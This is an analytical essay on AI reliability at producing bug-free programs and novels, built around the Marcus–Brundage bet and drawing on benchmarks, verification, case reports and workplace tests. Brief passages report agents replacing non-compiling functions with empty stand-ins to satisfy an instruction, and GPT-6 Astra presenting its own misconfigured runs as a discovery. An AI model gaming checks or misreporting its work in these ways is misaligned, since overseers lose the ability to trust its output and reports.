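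Snorkel AI later compared Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each had a tasteful solve on 33 tasks. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, while at least one succeeded on 55. Someone who could recognise the best of the three attempts would therefore get two-thirds more good solutions than from any one model. But recognising it takes expertise that the bet's non-expert user doesn't have.

The structure of the code matters most when a program has to grow. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs in ProgramBench with the models' versions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The models' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, against 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. They also had far fewer functions, which were longer. The models' programs may be shorter partly because they left out features. Being short can also be a virtue, and the judges of the bet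 may have to decide how to treat a good program that needs only 6,000 lines. But code in a few large files with long functions is usually harder to change safely.

The first edition of *ViBench* tested whether quality falls as agents build on their own work. Agents did better at adding features to a stable, well-made program than at creating one from scratch. Seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code, and complete failures became much more common. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, got 46% of its programs fully right on the first try. The rapid gains on *ViBench 2.0*, where every product grows through a series of requests, suggest that newer models are much better at extending their own code.

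### Security faults

Ordinary tests are especially poor at finding security faults, because they check that a program does what it should but seldom that it does nothing else. For example, a test may confirm that a customer can open invoice 1041 but not check whether the same customer can open someone else's invoice by changing the number in the web address to 1042.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write the server side of web applications, tested whether the programs worked, and then attacked them. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) used 200 feature requests from real projects, chosen because human programmers had introduced a security fault when building the same feature. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and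 secure for only 10.5%.

Those tasks were designed as traps, so the second result is weak evidence of how often faults occur in ordinary work. The models are also more than a year old. Both studies do show that the gap between passing tests and being safe can be very wide, and the clicking tests in the web benchmarks would not detect most such faults. Vals AI asks visitors not to enter sensitive data or reuse passwords in the sample applications it hosts.

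### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification avoids the main weakness of testing because a proof covers every possible input. The example below is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and returns the larger of two whole numbers.

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
  ensures m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
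}
```

The three lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification. They require the result *m* to be at least as large as *a*, at least as large as *b*, and equal to one of them. The line in braces is the program. The proof has two cases:

1. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the program returns *a*. This result equals *a* and is at least as large as *b*, so it meets all three conditions.
2. Otherwise *b* is larger than *a*, and the program returns *b*, which meets them for the same reason.

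This short argument covers every pair of numbers, though there are infinitely many. Dafny finds such a simple proof by itself. For larger programs, someone has to supply many intermediate steps, which is why formal verification has been rare. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the verification of the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C, a little less than the bet requires. The proof took about 20 person-years.

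AI is making it much easier to prove that programs are correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write code, mostly small programs, along with a proof that it met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The next year, Meta's agents wrote about 500,000 lines of Lean from mathematics textbooks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current systems can do. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, wrote in 2026 that a colleague had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

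A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than any test score, but it establishes only that the program meets its specification. If the programmer had left out the third condition in the example, a program that added the two numbers, ignoring their signs, would pass, because the sum is never smaller than either number. It would return 12 as the larger of 5 and 7. Similarly, a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy the condition that decompression restores the original.

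Bugs can also occur where verified code interacts with the rest of the computer. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most came from wrong assumptions about surrounding software, and some were in the specifications and the verification tools.

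Writing specifications may be harder to automate than writing proofs. *Verina* (2025) tested models on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 small problems in Lean. With one attempt at each, the best model wrote correct code for 61%, a satisfactory specification for 51% and a valid proof for less than 4%. Models have become much better at proofs since then, partly because Lean checks proofs automatically. But no checker can test whether a specification matches what the user had in mind.

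This matters most for the bet's non-expert user. The owner of a clinic might ask for an appointment system and say that no doctor should ever have two patients at once. An AI system could turn that rule into a formal specification and prove that its program meets it. But a program that refuses every booking would also meet the specification, as would one that books patients on public holidays or keeps a slot blocked after a cancellation, two cases the owner didn't think to mention.

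A good system would ask about such cases before writing anything. It could describe concrete situations in ordinary language, such as a patient who cancels an hour before the appointment, and let the owner decide what should happen. That would catch many misunderstandings, but only in situations the system or the owner had thought of.

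## Case reports: programs and books that AI has produced

The largest programs that AI agents have written come from company projects rather than benchmarks. The companies built them for their own use or to test the agents' limits, and then published accounts of the work. These reports describe software of up to a million lines, far more than the 10,000 in the bet between Marcus and Brundage. But experts directed the agents in every case, and in the most successful cases the agents started from a program that already worked.

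### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to state when the program should free each piece of memory. Mistakes in freeing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects many programs that contain such mistakes.

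In May 2026 Sumner had AI agents translate Bun from Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, as many as 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of Rust, two others looked for errors without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. The translated code did not work at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. Then they ran Bun's tests and kept repairing the code until every test passed on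 all six platforms Bun supports.

Sumner wrote little of this code but supervised closely, reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. At one point he told them to make every part of the program compile, and they replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and at the prices it charges customers, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

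The tests were unusually thorough. On one version of Linux, more than 60,000 of them made nearly 1.4 million checks. They could run unchanged on the new program because they are written in a relative of JavaScript rather than in Zig. Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any.

By 8 July people had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, so the rate is 0.024 faults per 1,000 lines, about a quarter of the best rate that McConnell's handbook gives for released software. But the comparison favours the port, because the count covers only eight weeks, during which most users still had the Zig version, and leaves out old bugs that the agents copied. Version 1.4.1, released in September, fixed 202 issues, according to Sumner's release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). That total covers the whole program, so it doesn't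 measure faults from the port.

Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion in Bun's Zig code, a check that something is true while the program runs, also added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust removes assertions of that type from the finished product, so the file was never added. The version that developers use for testing still worked. In another case, an agent had entered a temporary value for the size of a table and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

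Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he had thought the technology was not ready for such a port. But he asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch those in a million lines of new code that nobody has reviewed. Sumner did compare a lot of the Rust with the Zig by eye. To read all of it within the 11 days, he would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night.

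Kelley's objection is a good reason not to call the port bug-free, but a less convincing reason to prefer the old program. The port behaves like the original in everything the tests check, and Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less. Neither Sumner nor Kelley is neutral, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model and Kelley's relationship with Bun had broken down. Prisma, an outside company, tried running its customers' programs on the port and found that it behaved better than the previous version under the conditions that mattered to Prisma. The company added that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review.

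### GitHub's Copilot software

GitHub more gradually ported a program of similar size, the harness behind its Copilot coding agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Toub's figures, cited by Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the port took about three and a half months, $120,000 of computing and roughly three weeks of his own time, and would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

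Toub's agents replaced one component at a time inside the working product, whereas Sumner's had replaced everything at once. GitHub published 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. Users try each new part soon after the agents write it, and a sudden fault probably comes from the latest change.

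GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Milan Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the changes and built the connections to other programming languages. Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Confidence in most of the program therefore depends on automatic tests and the absence of user complaints.

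Ports suit agents well because agents can check the old program to answer almost any question about what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents still tend to miss things the old program does that nobody wrote down or tested. One way to catch these is to run both versions on the same input and compare the results. The developers of the web browser Ladybird did this when they used agents to port part of its JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines of Rust, in two weeks. Willison (2026) quotes their requirement that both versions produce byte-for-byte identical output. The developers reported no new faults. However, this check treats any bug in the old version as correct.

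In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thinks others can repeat Sumner's success if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and money to spend on an uncertain result. An untrained user with an idea for a new program may have the money but lacks the engineer and the tests.

### A C compiler without an original to copy

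Early in 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. These agents had a harder starting point, with no existing code to translate and no internet access. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The result can compile Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the video game *Doom*.

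Carlini wrote a short brief that specified a few design points but not how to implement them. No agent directed the others. Each chose its next task, usually the most obvious one, and wrote a small file to mark it as taken. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

This arrangement broke down when the agents reached Linux. Compiling Linux is one enormous job, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini's solution relied on GCC, a compiler that programmers have used for decades. It worked like this:

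1. GCC compiled most of the Linux source files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest.
2. If the resulting system ran, the new compiler had probably dealt with its share correctly.
3. If the system failed, the agent gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down which ones caused the trouble.

Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those required another technique.

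The compiler passes about 99% of the tests in most standard suites, so it is not bug-free, and Carlini lists several more serious limitations. On ordinary PCs, Linux needs start-up code of at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this step. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with optimisation turned off. The agents had also begun to write an assembler and a linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, but both were still buggy. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The agents seemed close to the limit of the program size they could manage.

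Outside opinion was fairly favourable. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. InfoQ was more guarded and titled its article *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). One concern is contamination, since the source code of several C compilers is public and Claude had probably seen some of it in training. The agents can't simply have copied GCC, because they wrote in Rust and GCC is written in C and C++. But C compilers are among the most thoroughly documented programs, so an unusual new program would better test whether agents can design software.

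Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models, and the report includes their failures. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real project. Because the task was the same each time, the report is more informative about progress than most.

### A browser, and a million lines at OpenAI

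Willison called the compiler "Anthropic's version of Cursor's FastRender project". Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had announced in January 2026 that its agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code. The browser was much less finished than its line count suggested. Programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that it would not compile, and that it used existing libraries for some of the basic work. After repairs it could display real web pages, though with visible faults.

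OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a longer project that also began with no human-written code. Agents running GPT-5 set up the first files with the help of a few templates, and three engineers then directed the work. After five months, the team had accepted roughly 1,500 pull requests and had about a million lines, including internal tools and documentation as well as the application. The engineers instructed agents every working day, so their role was closer to managing a very fast group of programmers than to ordering a program from a description.

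### Which conditions of the bet each project meets

All five programs are at least ten times as long as the bet requires. They differ on the other conditions.

| Project | From a plain-language description? | For a non-expert? | Bug-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | No, from a working program and its tests | No, Bun's creator directed it | No, 19 known new faults by July |
| GitHub's Copilot software | No, from a working program | No, a senior engineer directed it, with a team | Not established |
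| C compiler | Partly, from an expert's brief, existing tests and GCC | No, an AI researcher directed it | No, it fails some tests |
| Cursor's browser | Yes, from a general goal | No, Cursor's engineers directed it | No, at first it did not compile |
| OpenAI's application | Yes, from engineers' instructions | No, three engineers directed it | Not established |

The bet also excludes gluing existing libraries together. The C compiler meets this condition best, since it uses only Rust's standard library. Bun still relies on large components that other people wrote, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari. But the agents translated hundreds of thousands of lines around those components, which is more than gluing. Cursor's browser is the most doubtful case.

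The two ports and the compiler cost between 15 and 21 cents a line. At that rate, a program of 10,000 lines would cost around $2,000, far below the bet's limit, so money does not seem to be the obstacle. The bet also limits human effort to 10 person-weeks. That would cover Sumner's 11 days and Toub's three weeks, but it might not cover the time of Toub's teammates as well. Three engineers working full-time for five months, as at OpenAI, would exceed the limit, at about 65 person-weeks.

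These projects are strong evidence that length alone does not defeat AI systems. If errors built up with every line, as in LeCun's argument, nobody could have got half a million lines of Bun to pass its tests. The agents made thousands of errors, then used feedback from the compiler and the tests to remove them. The projects are much weaker evidence about the rest of Marcus's prediction. In the ports, the hard decisions about what the program should do had been made years earlier, and in the other projects an expert was available to make them. In no case did a non-expert use AI to produce a new program with a credible claim to be free of bugs.

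### Novels

Books are harder to document than programs. Software teams normally keep a complete history of their code, so an outsider can often check which changes came from an agent. A published novel has no such history, so readers have to rely on the author's account of how much of the work was human.

The best-known prize-winning novel written with AI is mostly human work. The Japanese novelist Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's highest literary honours, in January 2024 and then said that about 5% of the winning book, *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, came directly from a chatbot. Qudan later explained that this text appears where a chatbot answers a character's questions. The book therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI can write a prize-winning novel, though some headlines implied that it can.

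*Death of an Author*, a short murder mystery from 2023, has nearly the opposite proportions. The journalist Stephen Marche used several language models to produce about 95% of the words. Dwight Garner of the *New York Times* called it "arguably the first halfway readable A.I. novel". But Marche devised the plot, wrote detailed instructions for each passage and chose what to keep. A percentage of words is therefore the wrong measure for the bet's limit on human involvement, because a person who writes only 5% of the words can still make most of the decisions that determine whether a book is good.

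Some authors don't disclose that they used AI. A careless mistake exposed one in 2025, when readers of a self-published fantasy romance found a chatbot's note in the middle of a chapter, explaining that it had rewritten the passage in the style of another novelist. Authors who expect a hostile reception have good reason to hide their use of AI, so the novels known to be machine-written may be worse than those nobody has noticed. Reviews of known AI novels are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, and blind comparisons by readers are more informative.

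### What a success leaves out

One success is enough to show that something is possible. Since May 2026, sceptics can no longer reasonably doubt that agents can port half a million lines of code that people depend on. But ten published successes could come from ten attempts or a thousand, and case reports seldom include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

Failed attempts are easy to hide or forget. In an account of how it carries out large ports, Anthropic explains that the worst outcome used to be years of wasted work, whereas now "you delete the branch and try again". This is an advantage for programmers, but they seldom write blog posts about the branches they delete. The Bun port could have been deleted too. While it was under way, Sumner wrote in a comment, later quoted by the Hacker News user legerdemain, that there was a "very high chance all this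 code gets thrown out completely". If he had thrown it out, few people outside the company would have counted it as a failure of AI, because he had never promised a result.

Microsoft kept a ten-month record of an agent's work on the core of .NET, a platform with millions of lines of code that runs a great deal of business software. daily.dev's summary, *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, reports that the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team accepted 535 of them, or 61%. It also gives a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably leaves out requests that were still undecided. Success ranged from 84.7% for clean-up work to 54.5% for making code faster. Each pull request is a far smaller achievement than the port of Bun, but the record would be more useful to a manager deciding whether to use the agent.

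To make its case count as a test of Marcus's prediction, a team would have to publish the program's description and the standard for success before starting, then report every attempt, including those it abandoned. It would also keep every message people sent to the agents, so that outsiders could judge which ones a non-expert might have written. A non-expert could write "The booking page should show the price", but not Sumner's instruction never to run certain commands in Git, the software that tracks changes to code. People outside the team would test the finished program, and the team would keep reporting bugs for a fixed period, perhaps a year, because several of Bun's faults were found only when real projects ran into them.

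Even then, a single success would be weak evidence of reliability. If a team announced ten such programs and succeeded with all ten, it could say with 95% confidence that its success rate on similar programs was above about 74%, because a team with a lower rate would succeed with all ten less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate was above 95%, it would need 59 successes in a row. At $2,000 a program, the computing for all 59 would cost about $118,000, less than Sumner's port did.

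## Field data: how reliable are these systems at work?

Companies choose which projects to write about, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often AI systems fail in ordinary work. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models are unreliable, and that "a raft of studies" finding little financial return from AI seems to confirm it. He allows that the systems may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars investors are putting in.

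This complaint differs from his prediction about bug-free programs, because an AI system might build one excellent 10,000-line program and still fail too often to be worth using.

### When an unreliable system pays

Whether such a system saves time depends largely on how long it takes to find its mistakes. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report and two hours to check one. An AI system writes the first draft, and the analyst checks it and starts again from scratch if it is bad. Even if only 40% of the drafts are good, each report takes an average of eight hours instead of ten: two hours of checking plus six of rewriting. The system wastes time only if its success rate is below 20%.

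Now suppose that nobody checks. The company saves $500 of labour on each report, but a bad report costs it $100,000 on average. It then saves money overall only if fewer than 0.5% of reports are bad, so a system that is right 99% of the time loses money. Marcus's argument is much stronger for work where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, such as payroll software, than for work that somebody was going to check anyway.

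Marcus's essay includes financial figures but no error rates. He reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and Marcus links the fall to the upheaval at the top of Nvidia and to the November elections, neither of which has much to do with how often models make mistakes. He also mentions companies that rehired people after boasting about AI, but doesn't say how many.

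### What caused the Microsoft outage?

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world for about 24 hours. Marcus wrote the next day that "nobody will be surprised" if code written by generative AI turned out to be the cause. He had no evidence for this guess.

Microsoft said the same day that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* (2026). Three days later an executive, Charles Lamanna, traced it to a hidden defect in a fix from July, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) explains that the defect made servers unresponsive when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers,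 and North American usage was at its peak.

In ABC News's report, Lamanna does not say who or what wrote the July fix. Marcus's guess could still be right in that narrow sense, though Microsoft's denial counts against it. But Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the answer.

A few days later, Marcus (2026), in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*, grouped the outage with a nationwide halt to flights, a failure at United Airlines and a large cyberattack. He thought some of this was "probably" due to code that inexperienced people had produced with AI, but officials blamed old technology for the halt to flights. Marcus admitted that nobody really knows how much of the trouble comes from malice and how much from incompetence.

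Even a confirmed case of AI causing an outage would reveal little about reliability, because human programmers have been causing outages for decades. It would be more useful to compare how many serious failures AI and people each cause per thousand code changes, on systems of similar importance.

The outage does show how high the standard can be. In *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, Landymore (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying it used up "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". If 24 hours is ten years' allowance, Microsoft tolerates about two and a half hours of downtime a year, so the service must work 99.97% of the time. The company plans to deploy more AI agents to help its engineers diagnose such failures.

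### AI-written code in real projects

Several groups have looked for faults in AI-written code that developers were using or proposing to use. Most of this work dates from 2023 to 2025, so it covers older models.

The simplest method is to collect AI-generated code and inspect it. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, which first appeared in 2023, examined 733 snippets that developers had labelled as coming from AI assistants. About 30% of the Python snippets and 24% of the JavaScript ones had a security weakness. These figures are worrying, but the study didn't measure how often people make the same mistakes in similar code, so we can't tell whether the assistants made things worse.

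In a 2025 report, CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written partly by AI as in those that seemed purely human. But developers may give AI different work from their own. If they use it for unfamiliar work, they will see more faults in its code even if the AI is the better programmer. Some of the pull requests that seemed purely human may have involved AI, since many developers don't say when they have used it. CodeRabbit also gains customers if AI code seems to need review.

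Data on how often code is rewritten and how long it takes to review are also hard to interpret. GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code, found that developers were rewriting or deleting a growing share of new lines within two weeks of adding them, but it could not tell which of those lines AI had written. Another company, Faros AI, reported in 2025 that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. These results are consistent with AI moving work from writing code to checking it, but teams that adopt AI early may differ from other teams in many ways.

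*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this better. The researchers compared open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption. If automatic checks for suspicious code gave 50 more warnings in one project after it adopted Cursor, and 20 more in its counterpart over the same months, the estimated effect would be 30 warnings. This method removes any fixed difference between the projects and any trend they share. Projects that adopted Cursor produced much more code at first, but that gain soon faded, while the increases in warnings and code complexity lasted. The remaining confounder is that a team may adopt a new tool just as it begins an ambitious phase of work, which would bring more code and more warnings anyway.

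In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. So developers' own impressions are poor evidence of how AI affects their speed. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, which made the new results hard to interpret.

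Together, these studies make it likely that the AI tools of 2025 added faults and review work to many real projects. They are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which run tests and repair their own code far more than earlier assistants did.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the results.

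The first task was to rebuild a website that lets visitors experiment with an economic model of more than 40 parameters. Claude Code quickly made a site that worked and looked good, but many of its economic predictions were far from those of the original, and one of the main features was missing. The second task was to write an article from survey data. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments over two rounds and still felt he would be better off rewriting the piece from scratch. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text to one of them but invented the footnotes.

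By October the test had grown to six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

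The models that scored 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score does not measure how close they were to replacing anyone. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models, which a manager who read only the conclusions might have believed.

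Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which casts doubt on any harness that relies on a model to review another copy's work.

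These tests are much closer to real work than most benchmarks, but they cover only a few tasks at one unusual organisation, which set the standard and marked the results. It also seems to have judged the output as finished work, although Ho notes that his own drafts usually get a lot of comments. It would help to know how employees' first drafts score on the same lists.

### Tests drawn from many professions

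Larger tests cover more jobs, but they have to simplify the marking. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has spread through many professions more slowly than its benchmark scores would suggest, largely because benchmarks seldom measure sustained, economically valuable work. Their test, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 fields, each a project that a professional has already completed. An agent works on a computer until it has finished, and a program then checks the files it leaves.

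Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* with a pass rate of 38.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. Their average scores, which presumably give credit for partly finished work, are much higher, at 63.2% and 59.3%. As in Epoch's test, the models complete most of a task more often than all of it.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to spread a benchmark's tasks across the whole economy, since many jobs will never justify paying for the best models. They have built a rival benchmark around fields such as chip design and law. Their objection has some force here, because an agent that fails in one profession may still succeed in another, so a low average over 55 fields is compatible with a high success rate in programming.

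The standard of success matters at least as much as the choice of fields. Two tests from 2025 gave very different results. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, used 240 real freelance projects, and people judged whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of them (2.5%). According to figures that a reader posted under Hong and colleagues' article, about 46% of the failures were below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or in an unusable form. Many of the projects involved animation, architecture or product design, which are hard for systems that work mainly in text.

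*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested AI on more than 3,000 job tasks that a person can do in writing. People who do those jobs provided over 17,000 evaluations of the answers. For tasks that take a person three or four hours, about 65% of the answers from models of late summer 2025 were good enough to use. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index, measured within a few months of that result, was 2.5%. That test required a complete project as good as a professional's, while the MIT study required only a minimally sufficient piece of writing.

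In Epoch's February essay, agents failed all three of Ho's tasks, even though GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations. Ho suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear limits because testers can run them quickly and often.

### Ceiling and floor

Most of these scores count how often a model succeeds on one attempt, so they don't separate its ceiling (what it can do at least some of the time) from its floor (what it does every time). If a model answers a question correctly on three attempts out of four, the question is below its ceiling but above its floor.

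*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and 18 models each tried them repeatedly.

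The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of task variants if a model succeeded at least once. When they required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 86% and the best reached 92%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse on this stricter measure, with the lowest scoring below 20%. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose much more reliability than it would expect from the usual scores.

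Part of the disagreement about what AI can do comes from the difference between its best and worst results. A demonstration needs only one good result, while a business that processes 10,000 invoices a day depends on how good the worst results are. In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, "reliably" also refers to the worst results.

However, 86% is not the success rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The test is therefore a collection of known weak points, much like Marcus's lists of mistakes, but with fixed questions and a proper count.

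It also has limited relevance to novels and programs. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The models answered in one turn without tools, so they could not test and correct their answers as a coding agent does.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a more favourable view of the newest systems. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he thinks that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It still falls well behind people in places, but in his experience the gaps "no longer" consist of simple errors or hallucinations. This is one person's impression of one model, but it is compatible with the exam if simple errors in text have become so rare that someone can use a model for weeks and hardly notice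 them.

### How long the failures last

Field data can show that a system fails under real conditions, where instructions are messy and mistakes have consequences. But by the time researchers have collected and analysed a year of code, developers have usually moved on to other models, which may not fail in the same way.

The scores have risen quickly. The best agent passed 26% of Agents' Last Exam in June 2026, according to an earlier Snorkel AI article, *Agents’ Last Exam*. The later leaderboard shows 38.2%, though the set of tasks may have changed in between. The average on the hardest group of tasks was still below 1% in June, according to Snorkel AI's summary of a talk on *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026). In the MIT study, success on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% in spring 2024 to about 65% in late summer 2025. The researchers projected that models would do most written tasks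 acceptably 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, but that near-perfect success would take several more years.

In Epoch's tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while OpenAI's did not change. Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Automation can become useful quite suddenly in this way, because it saves little work if every chart needs correcting but a lot if the charts are nearly always right.

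Errors of judgement about what a result means have persisted across several models, and no automatic test catches them. In February Claude Opus 4.5 made up explanations that its survey data did not support. In October GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and in November the newest models still had trouble picking out the important findings. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

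If that pattern continues, generative AI will become reliable at writing programs sooner than at writing novels, though working out what a user wants from a program may stay difficult for longer.

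## Is it the model or the software around it?

Generative AI's strongest results at long tasks come from coding agents, all of which combine a language model with surrounding software, called a harness. Marcus thinks the harness deserves much of the credit. In April 2026 he called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest advance in AI since the language model, and argued that its success vindicated neurosymbolic AI rather than scaling.

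### The 486 branch points

Marcus drew his evidence from the leaked source code of Claude Code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of the program that accidentally included a file that let anyone read the code. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines, and that Anthropic had confirmed it.

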